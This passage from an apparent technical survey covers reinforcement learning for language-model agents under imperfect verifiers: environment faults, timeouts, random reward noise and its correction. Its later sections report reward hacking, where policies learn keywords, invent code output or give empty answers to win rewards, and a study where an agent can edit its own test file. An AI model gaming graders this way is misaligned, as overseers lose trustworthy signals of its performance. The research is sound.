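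When an agent program retries a request to the model, the training record also contains the abandoned response alongside the one the program used. This happens in *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which trains models through existing agent programs, such as Claude Code, that manage tools and retries on their own. Its training system keeps the branch with the longest valid continuation and drops the others. It also waits until the number of records stops changing before it assembles an attempt, because the program may still be retrying in the background after a request appears to have ended.

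### Deciding who caused the failure

Excluding environment faults requires a rule for distinguishing them from failures the agent caused, because an agent that can run any command can also crash its own sandbox. The table compares the rules that four training systems use.

| System | Leaves out of the update | Still scores |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Master* | Container failures and server errors | Attempts that reach a time, turn or token limit |
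| *ClawGym II* | Connection errors, failed sandbox starts, and attempts with too many branches | The final state of completed attempts |
| iCoder-27B (Yang and colleagues) | Failures on a fixed list that remain after a retry | All other failures when the code runs |
| AppWorld study (Pu and colleagues) | Faults that the server attributes to itself | Infinite loops, and crashes from memory that the agent used up |

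The AppWorld rule separates agent failures from environment failures most explicitly. If an agent's own code exhausts the memory, the attempt scores 0. If the system kills the agent's worker because another attempt used too much memory, the trainer excludes the agent's attempt. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that the server can misclassify a crash. When it labels a crash that the agent caused as a server failure, the trainer discards a real failure and the policy looks better than it is. When it labels a server failure as the agent's, a false failure remains in the data.

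A rule that excludes too many attempts also changes what the agent learns. If wrong answers are penalized but crashes are not, training makes wrong answers less likely without discouraging crashes, so crashes can become relatively more common. The *ClawGym II* rule of discarding attempts with excessive branches carries some of this risk. *ClawGym II* says that such branches usually mean repeated or failed generation. The policy itself may be causing these problems, and discarding the attempt removes the penalty for them. iCoder-27B's training is stricter because it excludes only the failures on a fixed list and counts all others against the model. It also halts when too many attempts have no verdict, so that a broken grader can't remove most of the data unnoticed.

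The opposite policy is to punish crashes more than ordinary failures. When Pu and colleagues applied their method to software repair, they gave −0.2 to any attempt that ended in a crash, a timeout or no usable patch, and 0 to a patch that failed its tests. This teaches the agent to submit something testable. But dividing by the group's standard deviation can make the penalty much larger. In a group of 16, the size used in that run, if 15 attempts produced wrong patches and one crashed, the crash would get an advantage of −3.87 and each wrong patch +0.26. If a server caused the crash, the whole update for that task would be noise.

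Some attempts should be kept even though the environment malfunctioned. Failed downloads and missing packages are normal in software work, and a capable agent can often work around them. KAT-Coder's developers deliberately built faults into some training environments, including missing dependencies, temporary command failures and truncated output, so that the model would learn to continue despite them. Such an attempt can still be graded fairly as long as the agent had a way to recover and the verifier works.

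### When faults fall mostly on long attempts

When every step carries a risk of an environment fault, long attempts are interrupted more often than short ones, so the lost attempts aren't a random sample. Suppose a policy can solve a task by a quick method that takes 20 steps and succeeds 60% of the time, or by a careful one that takes 100 steps and succeeds 70% of the time. With a 0.2% fault rate per step, and crashes scored as failures, the observed success rates are 57.6% for the quick method and 57.3% for the careful one. Training would then slightly favour the quick method, even though the careful one has a success rate ten points higher when there are no faults.

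Excluding the crashes restores the correct rates of 60% and 70%, as long as faults are unrelated to whether an attempt would have succeeded. But the update is still missing about 18% of the careful attempts, compared with 4% of the quick ones, so it underrepresents the careful method. Restarting crashed attempts from the beginning refills the group but doesn't remove this bias, because a replacement counts only if it avoids a fault, and short attempts do so more often.

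Excluding attempts in which the environment failed can also make the policy look more successful than it is. In the data that *SWE-Master* collected from stronger models, attempts with more turns succeeded less often. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed, and successes take 40 steps while failures take 120. At the same fault rate, exclusion removes about 8% of the successes and 21% of the failures, so the success rate among the remaining attempts is 54%.

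Environment faults may remove the most training signal from the hardest tasks. If a task takes 200 steps and the policy solves it 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing a success without faults. With faults, that chance falls to 43%, whether the trainer excludes the crashes or scores them as failures. Only more reliable sandboxes, resumed attempts or larger groups can recover the lost signal.

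Yang and colleagues had a related problem with a limit on prompt length. It removed only a few training examples, but it also silently discarded more than two-thirds of the validation tasks from RealBench, a circuit design benchmark, so the validation score covered only the shortest tasks. Counting exclusions by task and by length would reveal this kind of bias. Pu and colleagues did not log how many attempts they excluded, so the size of any bias in their AppWorld results is unknown. To check for it, they suggest retraining with every excluded attempt scored as a failure and comparing the results.

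### Running out of time or space

Trainers limit how long an attempt may run, because one endless attempt can hold up a whole batch. In *SWE-Master* the limits were 150 turns, 5,400 seconds and about 108,000 tokens of context. An attempt that reaches a limit has submitted nothing, even though it hasn't crashed, and it usually gets a reward of 0.

Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ended this way, with the agent writing and revising its own tests but never submitting its patch. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. When the researchers graded the unfinished patches, 24.3% passed the official tests, so about 5% of all attempts had solved the issue but earned no reward. The researchers think the agent didn't submit these patches because it lacked confidence, which led it to check its work repeatedly, and because its own tests were too strict.

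They changed the system to grade whatever patch existed at the limit and give a reward of 0.5 if it passed. A passing patch submitted in time still earned 1. The table uses the standard GRPO formula to compare this with the alternatives for a group of eight attempts, with two correct submissions, four wrong ones, and two cut off at the limit, one of which had solved the issue.

| Rule for attempts cut off at the limit | Submitted, correct | Cut off, solved | Cut off, unsolved | Submitted, wrong |
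|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Score 0, then mask from the update | +1.73 | none | none | −0.58 |
| Exclude before normalising | +1.41 | none | none | −0.71 |
| Grade the patch, half reward | +1.60 | +0.44 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| Grade the patch, full reward | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

A score of 0 pushes the agent to submit in time, but it also discourages the steps that solved the issue. Masking avoids discouraging those steps, but it also removes the penalty for endless checking. An unsure agent then risks a negative advantage if it submits and nothing if it continues until the limit. Full reward encourages the steps that solved the issue but gives the agent no reason to stop. Half reward encourages the agent both to solve the issue and to submit in time. However, if the unsubmitted solution is the only success in the group, dividing by the standard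 deviation cancels the penalty for not submitting. *SWE-Master* doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it keeps the penalty.

The evidence on masking is mixed. According to Song and colleagues, training of DeepSWE, an earlier coding agent, was more stable when these attempts received a reward of 0 and were masked. When *SWE-Master* used the same rule, the reward fell steadily and training collapsed. Under the half-reward rule, the reward grew steadily and attempts became longer. *SWE-Master* suggests that the results differ because DeepSWE began reinforcement learning without first training on examples and used easier tasks, whereas its own model had already learned from long, varied attempts. It does not test this explanation separately. The comparison also does not cover excluding the attempts before normalising, which gives different advantage values.

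Grading what the agent left behind is worthwhile only if some of it is good. During iCoder-27B's training, the average reward was about 0.27 for the shortest responses and 0.02 for those near the length limit. The very longest responses repeated fragments of reasoning or code, and none earned a full reward. A tighter limit in that run saved computation and lost almost nothing. The agent must also leave something to grade. A coding agent leaves files in a repository, but a search agent that stops before answering may leave only a list of pages it has read.

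Some changes reduce the number of cut-off attempts without altering the reward. After every turn, *SWE-Master* shows the agent how many steps remain. Pu and colleagues based their AppWorld limit on the length of successful attempts at hard tasks, and on average only 0.18% of training attempts reached the length limit.

An agent reaches a turn or token limit mainly through its own actions, but a slow machine can also make it reach a time limit. With only a simple timer, the KAT-Coder attempts that timed out because of full disks would have been indistinguishable from attempts in which the agent worked too slowly. *SWE-Master* applies the same half-reward rule to all three limits, so a slow server can halve the reward for a correct patch. If the trainer records how long each attempt spent waiting for the sandbox, it can extend the time limit by that amount or treat the timeout as an environment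 fault.

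## Does random reward noise slow learning or stop it?

Theory predicts that random verifier errors, whose probability depends only on whether the result is correct, slow learning but don't change the final score, as long as J is positive. Experiments mostly confirm that learning slows but disagree about the final score, which falls by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than 30.

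### Why J scales the signal

Suppose a fraction s of the policy's attempts at a task are correct, and write FP and FN for the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates. A correct attempt then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, a difference of J. With c = 1 for a correct attempt and c = 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

E[r | c] = FP + J·c

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, which in a large group is q = FP + J·s. This removes the constant FP and leaves J·(1 − s) for a correct attempt and −J·s for a wrong one. Finally, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is √(q(1 − q)). On average, the advantage of a correct attempt then exceeds that of a wrong one by

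gap = J / √(q(1 − q))

With a perfect verifier, the gap is 1/√(s(1 − s)). Verifier errors change it through both J and the standard deviation. If the policy solves a task half the time and the verifier has 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, the gap falls from 2.00 to 1.70, or 85% of its clean value, matching J. The standard deviation has a larger effect on harder tasks.

*Rate or Fate?* turns this gap into a prediction about a whole training run. If w is the probability of a wrong answer and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case

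dw/dt = −η · J/√(q(1 − q)) · w²(1 − w)²

Everything on the right of the equation except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear. When J is zero, the rewards give the policy no direction, so it only drifts by chance. When J is below zero, wrong answers take over. As long as J stays positive, lowering it slows learning but doesn't change the outcome. The paper calls this "rate, not fate" and estimates that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as clean training.

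The factor w²(1 − w)² makes progress slow when w is near 0 or 1. Even with a perfect verifier, the policy improves about 45 times more slowly on a task it solves 2% of the time than on one it solves half the time.

The prediction assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of a false positive, every group is freshly sampled from the current policy, the update steps are small, and there is no KL penalty (the penalty for drifting from a reference model). The equation also follows only the average update. It ignores random variation in which attempts end up in a group, which strongly affects training on hard tasks.

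### A hard task with a good verifier

If the policy solves a task 2% of the time, 20 out of 1,000 attempts are correct. With the same verifier as before (5% false positives, 10% false negatives, J = 0.85), 18 of those 20 earn a reward, but so do 49 of the 980 wrong attempts. Only 18 of the 67 rewarded attempts, about 27%, are correct.

The average update still points in the right direction. A correct attempt is rewarded 90% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, so a correct attempt is 18 times as likely to be rewarded. Wrong attempts receive most of the rewards only because there are many more of them. If the errors are random, the false positives fall on different wrong attempts each time, and the policy is trained on 19 wrong attempts that fail for every one that passes.

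In a very large group, the gap is 3.40 for this verifier and 7.14 for a perfect one, so the signal falls by more than half even though J is 0.85. Groups of eight lose less of the signal because no advantage in them can exceed 2.65. Their gap is 2.06 for this verifier and 2.57 for a perfect one, so about 80% of the average signal remains.

But that average is very noisy in small groups. With a perfect verifier, 85% of groups of eight would contain no success and have no effect on the policy, and each of the others would reinforce a correct attempt. With the imperfect verifier, 57% of groups have no effect. In another 33%, exactly one attempt earns a reward and gets an advantage of +2.65, and that attempt is wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. About two-thirds of all groups that change the policy contain no rewarded correct attempt.

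Larger groups don't raise the 27%, but they average the errors over more attempts. According to *Rate or Fate?*, the random variation shrinks with the square root of the group size, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. Choosing easier tasks helps more directly, because a larger share of the rewarded attempts are correct. At these error rates, that share passes half once the policy's success rate exceeds 5.3%, and it reaches 82% at a success rate of 20%.

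### Flipping the rewards on purpose

*Rate or Fate?* tested the three regimes by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. It ran the tests on each attempt, then randomly flipped the verdict at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems the model solved at the first attempt. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

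| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The order of these results fits the theory. At J = 0 the model's performance hardly changed, although some models gain from random rewards, which a later section examines. At J = −0.1 the model lost nearly all of its performance, a surprisingly large effect for a J so close to zero. The researchers suggest that as the model got worse, its answers may have exceeded the length limit. The trainer scored those answers as 0, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

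With J = 0.7, the model had gained 5.8 points when training stopped, compared with 8.0 for clean training. The curves were still rising, so noisy training might have caught up in a longer run, but nobody tested this.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, with 16 attempts per problem and three tests per attempt. The reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, they with a fixed probability flipped every test result for all 16 attempts at a problem, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. The table gives the change in the share of tests passed on 90 validation problems late in training, relative to 89.0% without added noise.

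| Groups flipped | J | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The estimated losses stay within one point up to 20% noise, but the intervals include losses of about three points. The intervals reflect only variation between training runs (three to six per setting) on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty for new problems is larger. At 50% noise, where J is zero, the late score fell by 53.5 points on average and varied greatly between runs.

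Some of the learning did not depend on the noisy signal. A response without a code block received −0.25, and the researchers never flipped that penalty. Qwen3 8B began at only 48.7%, and its early responses often ran out of tokens before giving an answer. The model could therefore improve a good deal by learning to finish with a code block.

A smaller check on graduate-level science questions found no loss. The best scores were 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with 30% of groups flipped, but each setting had only one run.

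### Flipping whole groups or single attempts

The kind of flip matters as much as the rate. Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of corrupting 10% of the results, all with J = 0.8. The table shows the best validation score for each.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| All results in a group | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test, for the whole group | 89.3% | 89.1% |
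| All tests of one attempt | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Single test results | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Flipping a whole group lowers the score by about a point at most, while flipping separate attempts or separate test results lowers it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern was the same for both models.

When a whole group flips, each reward r becomes 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. The update equals the clean update with probability 1 − p and its negative with probability p, so on average it is (1 − 2p), or J, times the clean update. If all 16 attempts failed, they all appear to succeed after the flip, and the group still has no effect.

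If each attempt's reward has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, a group of 16 failures has an 81% chance of containing at least one false success, and the resulting update comes entirely from the flipped rewards. In groups with both successes and failures, flips also change how the attempts rank.

Few real verifiers invert all their verdicts on a problem during one visit and grade it correctly on the next, so the 20% tolerance applies to an unusually mild kind of noise. A flaky test that fails independently in each attempt is closer to the bottom two rows of the table.

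Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment with correlated flips, in which Lv trained models with PPO and flipped the rewards for all attempts at a question together. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% for clean training. At 50%, where J is 0, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress.

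Llama may have collapsed because it was already less stable. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MBPP with clean rewards, its score peaked at 65.8%, then fell to 50.5%. Their algorithm and tasks differed from Lv's, so their result doesn't explain Llama's collapse there, but it shows that a positive J doesn't guarantee a stable run.

### Why some studies report much larger losses

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that corrupted rewards weaken the learning signal and lead to a strictly worse final policy, which conflicts with the "rate, not fate" result. Gupta and Joshi report that independent random reward flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Differences in training set-up can explain much of the conflict.

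When the training budget is fixed, a lower final score can reflect slower learning. *Noise-corrected GRPO* trained for a fixed number of passes through the data. If noise halves the speed of learning, the noisy run ends halfway along the path that clean training completes, so it scores lower. The same applies to *Rate or Fate?*, which trained for 1,410 steps.

More training would not close the whole gap if there is a KL penalty, as in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. The penalty pulls the policy back towards its reference model, and training settles where that pull balances the reward. With a weaker reward signal, it settles closer to the reference model. *Rate or Fate?* gives an equation for the balance point. Suppose a penalty allows clean training to raise success on a task from 20% to 80%. With 20% false positives and 20% false negatives, the equation gives a final success rate of about 64%, however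 long training lasts. So the two theories agree once the penalty is included.

Clipping also limits the damage from noisy rewards. Without it, a false positive can keep raising the probability of a wrong attempt through every update on the same batch. *Noise-corrected GRPO* trained without clipping, and Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about six points.

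Plesner and colleagues calculate the exact effect of noise for flipped groups. While a token's probability ratio stays inside the clipping band, noise multiplies the average objective by 1 − 2p. Outside the band, noise also adds a term equal to −p·|A| times the ratio's distance from the band, where A is the advantage. This term pulls the ratio back, because clipping blocks further movement away from the old policy but not movement towards it. The result covers a single update on fixed data, so we can't use it to predict how a whole run will end.

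The experiments with mild results used clipping and no KL penalty, and most of them used correlated flips. The experiments with severe results used independent flips, a KL penalty and no clipping. No experiment varies all of these factors, so their relative importance is unknown. The choice of model also seems to matter. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, random errors generally delayed learning, but Gupta and Joshi note that one model, OLMo, finished with lower performance when the verifier rejected half of all correct answers.

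### False positives against false negatives

J weights both kinds of error equally, but at J = 0.3 the model in *Rate or Fate?* solved 16.0% of problems after training with only false negatives and 14.6% after training with only false positives. The standard deviation in the gap formula may explain the difference.

Suppose the model solves a problem 12.8% of the time, its average at the start of training. With 70% false negatives and no false positives, about 4% of attempts earn a reward. Dividing the rewards by their small standard deviation enlarges the signal. With 70% false positives and no false negatives, 74% of attempts earn a reward, and the standard deviation is more than twice as large. In a very large group, the gap in average normalized reward between correct and incorrect attempts is 1.56 with false negatives and 0.68 with false positives. In groups of eight, the gap is still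 larger with false negatives, but only by 0.75 to 0.60.

The rewarded attempts also differ. With false negatives alone, every rewarded attempt is correct. With false positives alone, about 83% of them are wrong.

The formula implies that the order reverses on easy tasks. At a success rate of 50% the two verifiers give the same gap, and above that, false negatives reduce it more. When the policy is nearly perfect and the verifier has no false negatives, almost every attempt earns 1, so the standard deviation approaches zero and normalisation amplifies the remaining signal. *Rate or Fate?* derives that the share of wrong answers then eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are any false negatives. The paper presents this as support for its experimental result, although it implies the opposite order. The derivation describes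 a late stage of training, which the model in the experiment hadn't reached because it still failed most problems.

The evidence for the harm from false positives is thin, because the 1.4-point difference comes from one model at one value of J. Plesner and colleagues trained with 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but they warn that their design can't separate the effects of the two. For each group of attempts, they made one random decision about whether to reject all the correct results and another about whether to accept all the wrong ones. If only the rejection happens, every attempt earns 0, and if only the acceptance happens, every attempt earns 1. Either way the group has no effect on training, so swapping the two rates makes no difference, except for a negligible one in groups with a format penalty.

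This section covers random errors. False positives do further harm when the policy can learn to trigger them, which the next section discusses.

### Correcting for known error rates

Someone who knows the verifier's error rates can adjust the reward so that it is right on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

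The *backward correction* inverts the formula for the expected reward. Since E[r | c] = FP + J·c, subtracting FP and dividing by J gives a number that averages exactly c:

corrected reward = (r − FP) / J

With the hard task's 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, a reward of 1 becomes +1.118 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.059. A correct attempt averages 0.9 × 1.118 − 0.1 × 0.059 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.05 × 1.118 − 0.95 × 0.059 = 0. Sumyk and Kosovan used this formula for their computer-use agents. It requires both error rates, and when J is small it magnifies the noise along with the signal. At J = 0.1, the two rewards are 10 apart.

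The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate. Instead of an advantage, each attempt gets a weight of FN if the verifier accepts it and FN − 1 if the verifier rejects it. For a correct attempt, the average weight is

(1 − FN)·FN + FN·(FN − 1) = 0

and for a wrong one it is

FP·FN + (1 − FP)·(FN − 1) = −(1 − FP − FN) = −J

With a baseline of 1, a perfect verifier would give correct attempts 0 and incorrect ones −1, so the average noisy update has the same direction as the noise-free update, scaled by J. In the example, an accepted attempt gets +0.1 and a rejected one gets −0.9.

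The forward weight is the verdict minus a constant, 1 − FN, so using it is the same as using the basic policy gradient with a fixed baseline. A fixed baseline doesn't change the gradient's average direction, and under random errors the uncorrected gradient already points the right way. The correction therefore adds less than it may seem to from the algebra.

The corrections can still help in practice. Dividing by J restores the reward's full weight relative to a KL penalty. Both methods also bypass GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel the corrections. Cai and colleagues put the corrected numbers directly into the update, where a lone false positive gets +0.1 or +1.118 instead of +2.65. It is unclear how much each change contributes to the benefit.

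They tested the methods on mathematics with four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and report that both came close to clean training under synthetic noise. The forward correction was more stable when noise was heavy. In the figures Gupta and Joshi give, it reached 31.2 when a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, against 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected noise also harmed skills that the training didn't target. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

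*Noise-corrected GRPO* likewise estimates the flip rates and adjusts the update. Under synthetic noise, this correction recovered the lost performance and sometimes beat noise-free training for Llama-3.2-1B. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points with real reward models, whose error rates were estimated from labelled examples.

### Getting the error rates wrong

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small verifier model. Suppose a rule accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and the model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejected ones. If it accepts 6 of them, or 10%, the estimate is 60 false negatives among the 600, which gives a rate of 60 / (400 + 60) = 13%.

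This method treats every answer that the rule accepts as correct and relies on the small model to classify the rest. Both assumptions are reasonable in mathematics, where rules rarely accept wrong answers, but the method would fail on the hard task above. The verifier there rejects 933 of 1,000 attempts, and only two of those are correct. A second verifier that wrongly accepted 5% of failures would add about 47 false reports to those two, which would put the estimated false-negative rate at 42% instead of 10%.

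Even knowing the exact noise rates doesn't help when errors depend on the question instead of occurring at random. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi attribute to Zhu, the researchers replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model tended to give. The forward correction failed even with the true noise rates, and only rechecking the labels solved the problem. On a question with such a label, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts a common wrong one, so FN is 100% and J is negative on that question, no matter how high J is on average.

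Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell gradually as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%. The 100% figure overstates the noise, since 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct.

### From single answers to agents

The derivation of J assumes only a final reward and errors that depend only on whether the attempt is correct. It does not depend on the attempt's length, so it also applies to an agent that issues 100 commands. Sumyk and Kosovan's result is consistent with this, since their agent improved on Linux tasks where its judge had a J of only 0.23, but that judge's errors were not random. Gupta and Joshi conclude that researchers have audited how agents are verified but have not yet studied how verification affects training. None of the experiments with injected noise in their survey uses long, multi-step tasks.

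The noise tolerance measured on short problems is probably too optimistic for agent training. Agents often attempt tasks they rarely solve, where a few false positives outnumber the true successes. Each attempt also takes a lot of compute, so larger groups and longer runs, the two simplest ways to average out noise, require more compute than they do in mathematics. If J = 0.5 doubles the number of steps needed, the slowdown will lower the final score of a team that has only enough compute for the original number.

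The errors are also less random. Flaky and overly lenient tests belong to particular tasks, so an average can hide tasks on which training makes the model worse. If J is 1 on nine-tenths of the tasks and −0.5 on the rest, the average is 0.85, but updates from the last tenth push the model towards wrong results. Environment faults can also make errors depend on the length of a solution. If the trainer scores crashes as failures, long correct solutions get more false negatives than short ones, and further training strengthens the resulting preference for short solutions instead of averaging it out.

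## What happens when the agent learns to trigger a verifier's errors?

Training can raise a verifier's false-positive rate when the errors are systematic, because each wrongly rewarded attempt makes similar attempts more likely.

Suppose a model answers 20% of arithmetic questions correctly. The verifier accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts any response that contains a certain keyword. At the start, 10% of both right and wrong responses contain the keyword. A response with the keyword gets a reward of 1, and one without it gets 0.2 on average. In a large group the mean reward is 0.28, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, responses with the keyword get an advantage of +0.72 and the others average −0.08. By the time half the responses contain the keyword, the false-positive rate has risen from 10% to 50% and J has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5. Once every response contains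 it, every reward is 1, J is 0 and the policy learns nothing more. If the verifier had instead accepted a random 10% of wrong answers, J would have stayed at 0.9.

### Triggers planted in an arithmetic verifier

To create this situation, Egashira and colleagues added one error rule to an otherwise perfect verifier in each training run. They trained two base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps with four attempts per question. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. The table shows the share of correct attempts on 500 new questions after training.

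| Error rule | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

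The two keyword rules have the same form, but one produced a plateau and the other a collapse. When the verifier rewarded "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of its response and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. When the verifier rewarded "python", the model wrote Python-like code and, since nothing ran the code, made up the output. It did this in place of the step-by-step arithmetic that leads to right answers. With 16 attempts per question, the Qwen model trained on "Certainly" still solved 90% of the questions at least once, almost as many as the cleanly trained model. The one trained on "python" solved 4%, compared with 86% for the untrained model.

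Learning also plateaued under the rule that accepts near misses, because by about step 50 the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer and nearly all rewards were equal. The researchers then halved the accepted range by accepting near misses on only one side of the true value. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final result worse, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Ranking verifiers by their error rates before training can therefore put them in the wrong order.

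Systematic false negatives did less damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. But if the verifier rejects every correct answer on a subject, the policy can't avoid the error and learns nothing from those questions.

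### Which triggers spread

To find out why some triggers cause a collapse, the researchers ran about 60 more experiments, each rewarding a different three-word phrase. They compared the outcome with the phrase's initial frequency and its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to attempts containing the phrase:

C(t) = average of A* over attempts that contain t

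Suppose two of four attempts are correct, and a perfect verifier gives each correct attempt +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that appears in both correct attempts and one wrong attempt has a C of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = +0.33. A negative value means that attempts with the phrase tend to be worse than average. The table gives four examples.

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
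|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with correct work led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because training on correct answers spread them too. A common phrase associated with poor work caused a collapse, in which the model in the last row ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A rare phrase associated with poor work usually disappeared. The calculation above doesn't predict this, since any response containing the phrase earned full reward. Egashira and colleagues suggest that learning to answer correctly made the phrase rarer before it could spread.

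A policy can't exploit a trigger that it never produces. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the two base models had no effect on it. In another test, the verifier rewarded wrong responses of a certain length, which is hard to hit reliably. The false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and the errors only delayed training.

The trigger must also earn more reward than an honest attempt. When the "python" rule applied only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit it. A hack that always earns a reward of 1 is never worse than an honest attempt, but one that earns 0.5 on average is worse once the model solves more than half the questions.

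These results held across three random seeds, three algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the researchers chose the error rules and applied each one to every question, whereas a real test suite has different flaws on each task.

### Weak tests that barely changed the model

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured the effects of such flaws by training two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 short Python problems. One version was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using a replacement set of about 105 per problem. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps each, and the study fixed its main analysis before collecting the data.

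The version trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On new problems, graded with the larger test sets, it scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Both versions had improved on the original model. Most of the extra training reward therefore came from easier grading, although the study could not reliably detect a real loss smaller than about 1.5 points.

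The false-positive share of rewarded programs also stayed almost flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth either, though one of them had too little data to rule out a rise of about four points. The 15% figure overstates the verifier's errors, because a manual audit confirmed only about half of the programs counted as false positives as wrong. In most of the other cases, the error was in the replacement tests.

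The weak tests reinforced some wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the larger test set, so only false positives received positive advantage. But the wrong programs did not converge on a common form. On the problem with the most wrong programs, all 55 confirmed ones were different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. The study concludes that the weak tests rewarded errors the model was already making and did not teach it new ones.

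The main difference from the arithmetic experiments is probably whether a flaw carries over between tasks. A keyword works on every question, whereas a wrong program that passes one problem's weak tests earns no reward on the next. The models in this study were also small and could not modify the tests. A stronger agent might find a trick that works across many weak test suites, such as tailoring its code to the tests it can see.

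### Judges that accept empty answers

A judge model's flaws usually carry over from one task to another, because the same judge grades every task. Gupta and Joshi describe several runs in which the policy found such a flaw. In a run by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase, which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In experiments by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, and the behaviour had set in within about 170 steps. An empty output is as harmful as the "python" trigger, because it is easy to produce and solves nothing.

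The variation between Li's runs suggests that whether the policy produces such an output early enough depends on chance. Other flaws take longer to find. When researchers planted eight biases in rubric judges, the policy began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A short trial run can therefore miss flaws that the policy would exploit in a longer one.

Huang and colleagues found that a policy hacked a judge that writes out its reasoning but not one that only outputs a score. Policies can also exploit fixed programs. In a test of logical reasoning, a program checked only whether the predicted labels were right, and policies learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule behind them. The padded front-end code described in an earlier section, which static judges rewarded, is a milder case because the model still produced a page.

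### Agents that can change their own grader

A coding agent may be able to edit the files that decide its reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a number game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that contains the problem and the file that contains the test. Its reward depends on whether the test reports success. A separate check, hidden from the model, measures true performance against the original problem.

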